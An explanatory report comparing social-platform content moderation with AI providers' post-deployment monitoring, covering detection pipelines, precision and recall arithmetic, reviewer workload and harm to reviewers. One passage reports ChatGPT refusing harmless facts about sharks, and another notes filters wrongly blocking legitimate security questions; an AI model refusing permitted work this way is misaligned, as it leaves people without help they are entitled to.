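# What content moderation on social platforms teaches about monitoring AI systems after release

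## How does a moderation operation work, and what is its counterpart at an AI company?

Content moderation means finding content or accounts that break an online service's rules and acting on them. Large social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have done it for about two decades, using software, paid reviewers and complaints from users. AI providers, the companies that run generative AI systems, now do something similar. OpenAI, which provides the chatbot ChatGPT, scans conversations for signs of harm, passes some of them to staff and closes accounts. This is called post-deployment monitoring, which means watching what people do with a released AI system, and what the system produces, to find and correct harm. Platforms have been doing such work, and making mistakes at it, for much longer than AI providers, and they have published some of the results.

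### A threatening post on Facebook

Suppose a Facebook user posts a photograph of a neighbour's house, names the street and adds that somebody ought to pay the man a visit tonight. The post mentions no weapon or injury, so whether it breaks the rules depends on the wording of the *Violence and incitement* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta removes threats that could lead to death and most threats of serious injury. It leaves up angry talk that it considers non-credible, such as the hope that somebody kills "the terrorists". It removes a veiled threat only if the post contains a sign of menace, such as knowledge of where the target lives, and either the target has reported it, the target is a child, or local experts have confirmed that violence could be imminent. The post about the neighbour meets the first condition because it shows where he lives, but it may well stay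 up until he reports it.

User reports are the oldest way of finding posts that may break a platform's rules. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes an early system that relied on people to report content they thought inappropriate, which staff then judged item by item. Software now finds most of these posts. A model called a classifier scores how likely a post is to belong to a category, such as threats of violence. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that then uses the score to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer.

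Meta also compares new posts with ones it has already judged. The usual technique is hash matching, which recognises copies of known images or videos by comparing digital fingerprints. Near-copies are harder to handle. Meta gives the example of a picture with a false health claim, a screenshot of the same picture with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can easily tell that the screenshot should be removed and the corrected version left up. Software that matches too strictly misses the screenshot, while software that matches too loosely also removes the corrected version. On a service of Facebook's size, the second error means removing millions of harmless posts.

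A flag, set by software or a user's report, marks an item that may break the rules. Flagged items that need a human decision go into queues, and each reviewer works through one. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers, who together cover more than 80 languages and often specialise in a region or a type of violation. When judging a post depends on context, as it usually does with bullying, Meta sends it to a team with the right language and subject knowledge, according to *How review teams work*. Reviewers sometimes also get background, for instance on a slur that some people have reclaimed. Cases that remain unclear are escalated, meaning they go to specialists in the operations or policy teams.

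In the neighbour's case, the reviewer sees the photograph, the street name and the target's report, and removes the post. Meta can also disable the account, and it works with the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm.

The author may then appeal, or ask the company to reconsider. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), starts from the premise that no moderation process is fully accurate. Appeals correct some of the errors and show a company how well users understand its rules. Facebook was slow to help users understand its own. It did not release the detailed instructions its reviewers were already using until 2018, with Meta's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*. A few of the hardest cases now go to the Oversight Board, an outside panel whose recommendations Meta answers in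 public.

The last stage is publication. Meta now publishes figures twice a year, including prevalence, the share of all views that involve a given harm, estimated by random sampling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025, or about 15 views in every 10,000.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside contractors for content moderation and more on newer AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described these as tools that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta reported that in early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, and its error rate was more than 60% lower. Meta gave these ratios without the underlying counts. Under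 the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still make the most serious decisions, including the final ones on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

### From platforms to AI providers

Dave Willner has worked in both industries. In 2010, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook were deleting nudity and praise of Hitler by hand, using a one-page checklist. Willner began drafting fuller "community standards", which grew to hundreds of pages and were eventually enforced by thousands of reviewers, most of whom worked for outside firms. He later built a policy team at Airbnb and then became head of trust and safety (the industry's name for this field) at OpenAI.

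Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, reproduced a Harvard talk in which Willner argued that moderation methods had also moved from social platforms to AI companies. Providers control a model partly by checking prompts and answers, which Willner regarded as content moderation wrapped around a model. When training a model with reinforcement learning, developers collect examples of the answers they want and adjust the model to produce more like them. Someone has to sort those examples first, which is the same work a content reviewer does. The results can go wrong in ways familiar from moderation. Willner recalled that ChatGPT would not give facts about sharks when it was new, because OpenAI had trained it to avoid violence and the training also affected its answers about dangerous animals.

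Content moderation's labour arrangements carried over to AI companies too. Just Security recounts that OpenAI had workers at an outsourcing company in Kenya label tens of thousands of items, including descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team compared the team's work to running through fifteen years of moderation decisions at speed.

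Content moderation now also draws on AI models. When OpenAI's staff first got access to GPT-4, Willner and a few engineers gave it a written policy and asked it to classify content by that policy. Within a week or two, its decisions matched Willner's more than 90% of the time. Agreement with one expert is a limited test, and in the comparison OpenAI published in 2023, experienced human moderators still did better than the model. Meta's new enforcement tools nonetheless use the same kind of technology.

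### A worrying conversation with ChatGPT

Suppose a man spends several evenings asking ChatGPT about a former business partner. He asks how to get over a betrayal, then when offices in the partner's district usually empty out, then how to force a particular lock. On Friday he writes that it ends tonight.

A platform's reviewers deal with what users write to each other. ChatGPT writes half of the conversation, so OpenAI needs rules for the model as well as for the user. Its *Usage policies* (2026) apply to the user, while its Model Spec sets out how the model should behave. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), which describes the whole process, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse instructions or planning help that could enable violence, but to keep discussing violence in news, history or fiction. Each of the man's early questions has an innocent reading, and only the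 sequence looks bad. OpenAI says it has improved its models' recognition of such patterns, after conceding in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of the safety training can weaken as a conversation grows long.

Automated systems also examine the user's content and behaviour, however the model replies. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among them. Users can report content too, but that route looks weak, judging by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, which describes a test by the campaign group.

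Once a system flags the conversation, trained staff read the flagged message and those around it, and look at the user's behaviour over time, with restricted access to personal information. OpenAI says this step is needed because software can pick up a signal of concern without capturing the intent behind it. A novelist researching a burglary might have typed the same question about the lock. The reviewer can dismiss the case or give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for more detailed review.

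If the reviewer finds an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the man's other accounts and try to stop him opening new ones. The company has also been adding to its milder measures. In October, *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat automatically when the user seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause an account after this happened several times. In November, *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) described warning screens and 24-hour suspensions for people who seek sexualised material about children (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

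When OpenAI finds signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts advising on difficult cases. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has never spelled out a target, a means and a time. A report to an outside authority is called a referral, and OpenAI made more than 200 to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, or how many led to arrests.

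The man can appeal his ban by email or through the support desk, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals and complaints from users in Britain. The company is further along in publishing information on some harms than on others. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. The company has promised a first Community Safety Report on violence for early 2027.

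| Stage | Threatening post on Facebook | Worrying conversation with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Community Standards for users | Usage policies for users, Model Spec for the model |
| Response during use | None from another speaker on Meta's behalf | Refusal or partial answer; automatic end to the chat |
| Detection | Classifiers, matching, user reports | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists, user reports |
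| Queue | Routing by language and subject | Routing of flagged cases to trained staff |
| Human review | The post and, where needed, its context | The conversation and the user's behaviour over time |
| Enforcement action | Removal, demotion, disabled account | Warning, pause, ban across accounts |
| Escalation | Specialists in operations or policy | Deeper investigation against structured criteria |
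| Referral | Police, for a genuine risk of physical harm | Police, for an imminent and credible risk to others |
| Appeal | To Meta; a few cases to the Oversight Board | To OpenAI |
| Public reporting | Twice-yearly figures, including prevalence | Counts of some reports; safety report due in early 2027 |

The two settings differ, most plainly because a post has an audience while a chat is usually private to one person and a machine.

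The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that sets duties for online platforms and search engines on moderation, appeals, audits and reporting, already affects both social platforms and AI companies. Under the DSA, users in the EU can complain to the company and then take the dispute to an out-of-court body. ConductAtlas, in a commentary on OpenAI's policies, considers EU users' procedural rights the most significant that any OpenAI users have. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the DSA, and the one for 2024 covers closed ChatGPT accounts as well as the web search inside ChatGPT.

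### Base rate, precision and recall

Four measures describe how well this detection works, and a small invented example shows what they mean. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations in an hour and 20 of them contain a real threat. The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is then 0.2%. A classifier flags 50 conversations. Reviewers read them and find 16 real threats and 34 harmless conversations, which might include a song lyric or an angry complaint about a printer.

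Each of those 34 is a false positive. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 16 out of 50, or 32%. Recall is the share of harmful items that get flagged, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. A company learns its precision by reviewing the flagged items. Recall is harder to know because the four missed threats are among the 9,950 conversations that nobody has opened. To estimate how many threats it missed, the company has to read a random sample of those conversations.

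With a given classifier, improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. If the company lowers the score at which the software raises a flag, it will catch some of the four missing threats but also send its reviewers more false alarms from angry printer owners. A better classifier can improve one measure without worsening the other. In November 2026, OpenAI released one for images of child sexual abuse, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Technopolis News reported that in early tests with partner companies, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. A similar gain in the invented example would cut the flags from 50 to 26 while still catching the same 16 threats. Precision would rise from 32% to about 62%, and recall would not change.

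Companies sometimes use these terms differently. Under the heading "enforcement precision", Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That figure is a share of everything people posted, whereas precision is ordinarily calculated as a share of all removals. If the service in the example deleted all 50 flagged conversations, about two thirds of the deletions would be mistakes, even though they would amount to only 0.34% of its traffic.

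## Why does automated detection flag so much that is harmless and miss so much that is not?

When a harm is rare, most flags for it will be false even if the classifier is good. Harmless items outnumber harmful ones so heavily that wrongly flagging a small share of them can produce more flags than there are real cases. A company can reduce false flags by adding a second filter or requiring more certainty before it acts, but both changes usually make it miss more real harm.

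### The arithmetic of rare harms

Precision follows from the base rate (b), the recall (r) and the false positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless items that the software wrongly flags:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b × r is the share of all items that the software correctly flags, and (1 − b) × f is the share it flags by mistake.

Suppose people have one billion exchanges with a chatbot, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful exchanges and 999,990,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall flags 9,000 of the harmful exchanges. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000,000 harmless ones. Its precision is then 9,000 out of 1,009,000, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would read about 111 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

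Better recall would hardly improve precision. Even if a classifier found all 10,000 harmful exchanges, only about 1% of its flags would be right. The false positive rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about nine in a million before half of the flags were right.

The same classifier would have a precision of 99.9% in a laboratory test where half of the exchanges were harmful. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, which is the share of exchanges that are harmful.

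### Adding a second filter

The usual remedy is to run the flagged exchanges through a second filter, which can be slower and more thorough because it processes far fewer exchanges. Suppose this filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate on the exchanges that reach it.

| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first filter | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
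| After the second filter | 8,550 | about 10,000 | 46% |

Nearly half of the remaining flags are now correct, but the second filter has also discarded 450 harmful exchanges that the first one caught. The first filter had already missed 1,000, so the whole system misses 1,450 of the 10,000 harmful exchanges, and its recall is 85.5%.

Meta already uses a filter of this kind. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), language models take posts out of the review queues when highly confident that the posts break no rule, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

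The 46% figure rests on the generous assumption that the second filter wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it. The first filter has already wrongly flagged these million exchanges, so they are likely to be harder than average to classify, such as crime fiction or a history student's questions about a massacre. If the second filter wrongly flags 20% of them, about 200,000 false flags remain and precision is only 4%. A second filter helps most when it uses information that the first one lacked, such as the rest of the conversation.

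Filters can also be arranged so that either one can stop an item. OpenAI has set up the checks on ChatGPT's image generator this way. A monitor examines the user's text and pictures, then the finished image, and blocks the request if either check finds a violation. This has the opposite effect on errors. If each check had 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would stop 99% of harmful requests and about 0.2% of harmless ones.

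### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the score at which a company acts on an item. Suppose the chatbot company raises the threshold on its first filter, and recall falls from 90% to 60% while the false positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.005%. The filter now flags 6,000 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, so precision rises to about 11%. Raising the threshold has avoided about 950,000 false flags, but the filter now misses another 3,000 harmful exchanges.

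Whether the lower threshold is worth the extra false flags depends on what a flag triggers. If it only sends the exchange to a second filter, a false flag uses a little computing and the lower threshold makes sense. But a million false flags would be a disaster if each one closed a user's account, even with a decent appeals process. A company can therefore set several thresholds on the same score, with higher thresholds for harsher measures.

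Meta publicly made a choice of this kind in January 2025, when it decided to focus automatic enforcement on illegal content and severe violations and rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. It wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong, excluding its action against large spam attacks. That implies a precision of 80% to 90% and hundreds of thousands of wrong removals a day.

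The company then audited its automated systems and kept those that made too many mistakes switched off while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers more signals. It also raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that by the summer they had fallen by more than 75%, measured weekly. But a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more careful. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, and that its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. SMEX, a digital rights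 group based in Beirut, argued that the improvement came partly from Meta looking for fewer violations.

Precision is a fairer test because it is the share of removals that were correct. Meta now publishes it alongside its figure for wrong removals as a share of everything posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Compared with the rough estimate for December 2024, that is a real but modest gain, much smaller than the 75% fall in American mistakes might suggest. The two measures need not move together, since the American figure is a count from one country and precision is a worldwide share, but the gap between them gives SMEX's criticism some support.

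At Meta's size, even 90% accuracy leaves many errors. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 a day, and 16.2 million on Instagram. In the following quarter, a software bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period.

Meta estimates precision by checking a sample of the content it has removed. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label each sampled item as violating or not; sometimes two people label it independently and a third settles any disagreement. The sample excludes everything Meta left up, so it cannot show what the higher thresholds missed. Prevalence gives some idea, because it covers content that stayed up long enough for people to see it. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content has changed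 most.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers label the samples |
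| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share has roughly tripled, but the higher thresholds do not account for all of the increase. Part of the rise in the third quarter of 2025 came from how the share was measured. For the second quarter, Meta accepted that its effort to make fewer mistakes had left more violent content in view. This explanation is the most telling because Meta had good reason to prefer another one. It responded with measures that included new guidance on enforcement, and by the end of the year a change to the detection software had brought the figure down again.

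Most other harms changed little. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. Meta's proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it, fell across a range of policies. This was partly deliberate, but it also meant that Meta relied more on users to see and report harmful posts before it acted.

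### Are language models better moderators than people?

A company needs a better judge to reduce both kinds of error at once, and many in the industry think language models are better judges than older classifiers or people.

In the Harvard talk that Iyer reproduced, Willner argued that people are bad at applying rules. At Facebook, twelve full-time employees who had been reporting child sexual abuse material for a year separately sorted the same set of images, and agreed only about 40% of the time on which ones to report. When Facebook first outsourced decisions on nudity to India, the reviewers took down photographs of people kissing and holding hands because they understood the words "sexually explicit" differently from the Americans who had written them. Reviewers who make a thousand decisions a day cannot keep consulting a hundred-page rulebook, so they work from a rough idea of what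 it requires until somebody corrects them.

Older classifiers inherit these faults because they learn from reviewers' past decisions. They also need thousands of new examples when a policy changes. A company can instead give a language model the written policy for each decision, and change the model's behaviour by rewriting a sentence. Willner accepted that models would make mistakes and have their own biases, but he thought the fixed biases of one model were easier to study than those of a workforce that turns over about every nine months.

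Just Security argued that low pay and poor training explain much of what goes wrong with human review, and that platforms could have hired reviewers directly and paid them properly. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison, GPT-4 matched lightly trained people but not experienced moderators. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that a model judges posts by how people used language in the past, whereas a post's meaning depends on current usage, the setting and the writer's intention. Rewriting the policy can deal with part of this problem, but only after somebody notices that usage has changed.

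The most informative recent test is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which used real posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers collected 1,000 posts at random, 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two researchers judged every post by Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then gave several models Bluesky's policy and asked them to judge the same posts.

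The researchers themselves judged 2.7% of the random posts harmful, compared with 83.7% of the already labelled ones. This difference greatly affected the results.

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Precision, labelled posts | Recall, labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
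| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

On ordinary traffic, between 45% and 69% of the models' flags were false, and the models missed at least a third of the harmful posts. Bluesky's own system, the most cautious, flagged no harmless posts in the random sample but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. The sample contained only 27 harmful posts, so catching one more would raise a model's recall by almost four percentage points. The differences between models therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between the models and Bluesky's system is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

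The results on the labelled posts look much better than they are, because flagging every one of those posts would have given a precision of about 0.84 and perfect recall. The models barely improved on that. Judging from their published scores, they wrongly flagged about two thirds to three quarters of the harmless posts in that group, compared with roughly 1.5% to 4% of the harmless ones among the random posts.

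This matters for layered filters, because a second filter in the chatbot example that wrongly flagged two thirds of what reached it would leave precision at a little over 1%, far below the 46% in the table. The comparison is rough, because Bluesky had labelled all of these posts, some through human moderators, and a model's "mistake" may reflect a real disagreement about where a rule ends. Still, it suggests that a filter's error rate on everyday traffic is a poor guide to how well it will do on items another filter has already flagged.

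The models did well on the other posts. None of them flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations. About 35% of the unlabelled lookalikes were harmful. The models flagged 84% to 88% of these violations, which Bluesky had missed, and 72% to 80% of their flags in this group were correct.

The models also flagged roughly half as many posts, and their overall scores improved, when Majumdar and colleagues gave them detailed rules and exceptions as well as the category names. Llama Guard, a model specially trained to recognise unsafe prompts and answers, did worse than the general model it was built from, even when given the full policy. Training on one company's list of harms may have made it worse at following another's.

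Written rules did not remove disagreement between the models. Gemma 4 often marked a post as rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 allowed the same post, citing an exception. The two human judges agreed well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is much more agreement than Willner found at Facebook, but the two judges were researchers applying a benchmark they had designed, so they are not typical reviewers.

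Other studies often combine precision and recall into a single score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is twice their product divided by their sum. On Bluesky's random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could detect content that advertisers like to avoid in 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Professional reviewers scored 0.98, ahead of every model. The test favoured people, because human reviewers had also set the correct answers, and its best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now well out of date. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells this kind of screening.

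Meta said in 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in selected policy areas. Later that year, it said the newest models beat both its existing software and its review teams at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. It published no scores for either comparison. Facebook provides firmer evidence. Adult nudity and sexual activity there fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models that it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. These results suggest that models already beat people at some well-defined tasks, while posts that depend on tone or context remain difficult.

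*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of moderation tools that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell to other businesses, found that the tools relied too heavily on words that name a group of people. They flagged harmless posts that mentioned such a group, and sometimes posts that argued against hatred. They also struggled with implied hatred, which accounted for about 20% of the misses the researchers examined. Friendly words in hateful posts accounted for another 10%.

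*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that the choice of test material can hide such weaknesses. Moderation models averaged 0.92 on hateful and harmless sentences written by a language model. On a broader collection, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. Performance dropped markedly on several sets of real tweets, which are evidently messier than machine-written examples.

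### Detection at AI companies

AI companies face the same problems, sometimes with far graver harms. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) explains that hash matching worked well on abusive images for years because a fairly limited stock of several hundred thousand images kept circulating. Hash matching cannot recognise a new photograph or a newly generated picture, so a company needs a classifier for those. The image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 is unusual because the company published detailed error rates with it.

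OpenAI's new classifier reportedly produced 48% fewer flags than its existing tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) attributes the figure to OpenAI's own evaluation of pictures that users had uploaded, whereas Technopolis News had attributed it to tests with partner companies. OpenAI also estimated that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

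The partners reported separate results, which are hard to compare because they measure different things. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. Fal's figure is precision at a high threshold, and SafetyKit's is recall for one type of image. Invideo AI's ban rate is neither, since a company may have reasons not to ban somebody whose image it correctly flagged.

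An average can also hide large differences in how well a classifier protects different groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) examines the document in which OpenAI reported the classifier's performance. The classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for each of the other racial groups. On those figures, it was two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child as one of a child from another group. The true gap may differ if the test images are unrepresentative, and the American racial categories in the data describe people's appearance only crudely.

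Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch some of these missed images but also produce more false flags in every group. Better training data might narrow the gap without adding false flags. Rodriguez and colleagues praised OpenAI for disclosing the difference and said it should now investigate the cause. Developers of similar classifiers do not publish such figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their products do better.

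Filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology are also difficult to get right because a harmful request and a legitimate one may use the same words. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal may both ask how a newly discovered software flaw works. False flags will therefore fall mostly on a small group of people with good reasons to ask. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's harmless exchanges concern security work, and all of a filter's false positives are among them. If the filter wrongly stops 0.1% of all harmless exchanges, it stops one in ten of those about security work, while almost nobody else is wrongly blocked.

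The most serious misuse is likely to be the rarest. If 1 exchange in 10 million came from somebody trying to make a biological weapon, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 90 real cases and about a million harmless exchanges in every billion. Only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct. A company might reasonably withhold an answer on such weak evidence, given the harm a miss could cause, but it would need much stronger evidence before it treated the user as a suspect.

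## How much can human reviewers handle, and what does the work do to them?

People have to review much of what software flags. A single imprecise filter can create work for thousands of reviewers, who decide quickly and sometimes become ill from what they see. Platforms are now handing much of this work to language models. AI providers need reviewers too, and a long conversation takes far more time to judge than a post.

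### How many reviewers do a million flags need?

Suppose the chatbot's billion exchanges all happen in one day. The first filter raises about a million flags, almost all of them false. If each reviewer makes 200 decisions a day, the company needs about 5,000 reviewers to check them all. The second filter cuts the flags to 18,550, which 93 reviewers can read. If the second filter instead wrongly flags 20% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, the company needs about 1,040 reviewers.

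The figure of 200 is realistic for a large platform. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, put the flags on Facebook at about three million a day and its reviewers at about 15,000, or 200 flags each. At that rate, a reviewer on an eight-hour shift has almost two and a half minutes per decision. Some reviewers work much faster. At the thousand decisions a day that Willner described, each gets 29 seconds, and TIME reported in 2022 that Facebook's reviewers in Nairobi had a target of about 50 seconds.

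| Time per decision | Decisions in eight hours | Reviewers for the first filter's flags | Reviewers for the second filter's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 960 | about 1,050 | 20 |
| 2.4 minutes | 200 | about 5,000 | 93 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | about 21,000 | about 390 |
| 1 hour | 8 | about 126,000 | about 2,300 |

Keeping 5,000 reviewers at work every day takes about 8,300 employees if each works 220 days a year.

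Companies also set accuracy targets. Newton (2019) reported in *The Trauma Floor* that Facebook expected contract reviewers in Phoenix to get 95% of their decisions right, as judged by a second check on a sample. When harm is rare, even reviewers this accurate can flag more harmless exchanges than harmful ones, as software can. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95% of harmful exchanges and 95% of harmless ones. If they read everything from the first filter, they will correctly flag 8,550 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the exchanges they flag will be harmful. If they read only what passes the second filter, they will wrongly flag about 500, and 94% of the exchanges they flag will be harmful.

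An accuracy target can also reward the wrong behaviour. A reviewer who dismissed every flag from the first filter without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Platforms' published accuracy figures have the same weakness. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected what eight platforms reported about their automated moderation in the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. TikTok reported 91.8% accuracy, although TikTok (2025) had announced 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of that year. The two figures probably measure different things.

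Reviewers may also miss a larger share of harm when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the chatbot example, roughly 1% of the exchanges from the first filter are harmful, compared with roughly half of those that pass the second. If reviewers behaved like the volunteers, they would recognise about 6,300 of the 9,000 harmful exchanges from the first filter, but about 7,950 of the 8,550 from the second. The company would catch more harm with the second filter, even though that filter discards 450 real cases. Reading text differs from searching pictures, so the true effect could be smaller.

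Reviewers matter much more for some harms than for others. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of removals in the EU for the first half of 2025 and how many of them were made automatically by software.

| Type of content | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
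| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

Software can usually recognise spam with little information about the people involved. Recognising threats and bullying depends on context, and these are also the categories that most resemble the conversations that might lead an AI provider to call the police.

Removal counts understate reviewers' workload because they leave out everything that reviewers allow. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The removals that did involve human review come to about 13 per working day for each of the 3,738 moderators that TikTok lists for the EU. Those moderators presumably spend most of their time on videos that break no rule and on other tasks such as appeals.

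### Harm to reviewers

In 2018, a former contract reviewer named Selena Scola sued Facebook, arguing that the violent material she had to watch had given her post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Facebook agreed in May 2020 to settle for $52 million. Newton (2020) reported in The Verge that the settlement covered 11,250 current and former reviewers in four American states. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive up to $50,000. Lawyers expected that as many as half might qualify for extra money, but this was a forecast about claims, and nobody had examined the whole group.

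The Guardian reported in December 2024 that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 people who had reviewed Facebook content in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama. He considered most of the cases severe. The diagnoses formed part of a lawsuit by 185 former reviewers against Meta and Sama. They are strong evidence that many of these people were seriously ill, but weak evidence of how common PTSD is among reviewers in general, because people who join such a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than those who do not.

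Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed content reviewers for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*. Reviewers who saw distressing content more frequently also reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms that come from witnessing what happened to others. The link was weaker among people who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot prove that the content caused the symptoms, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

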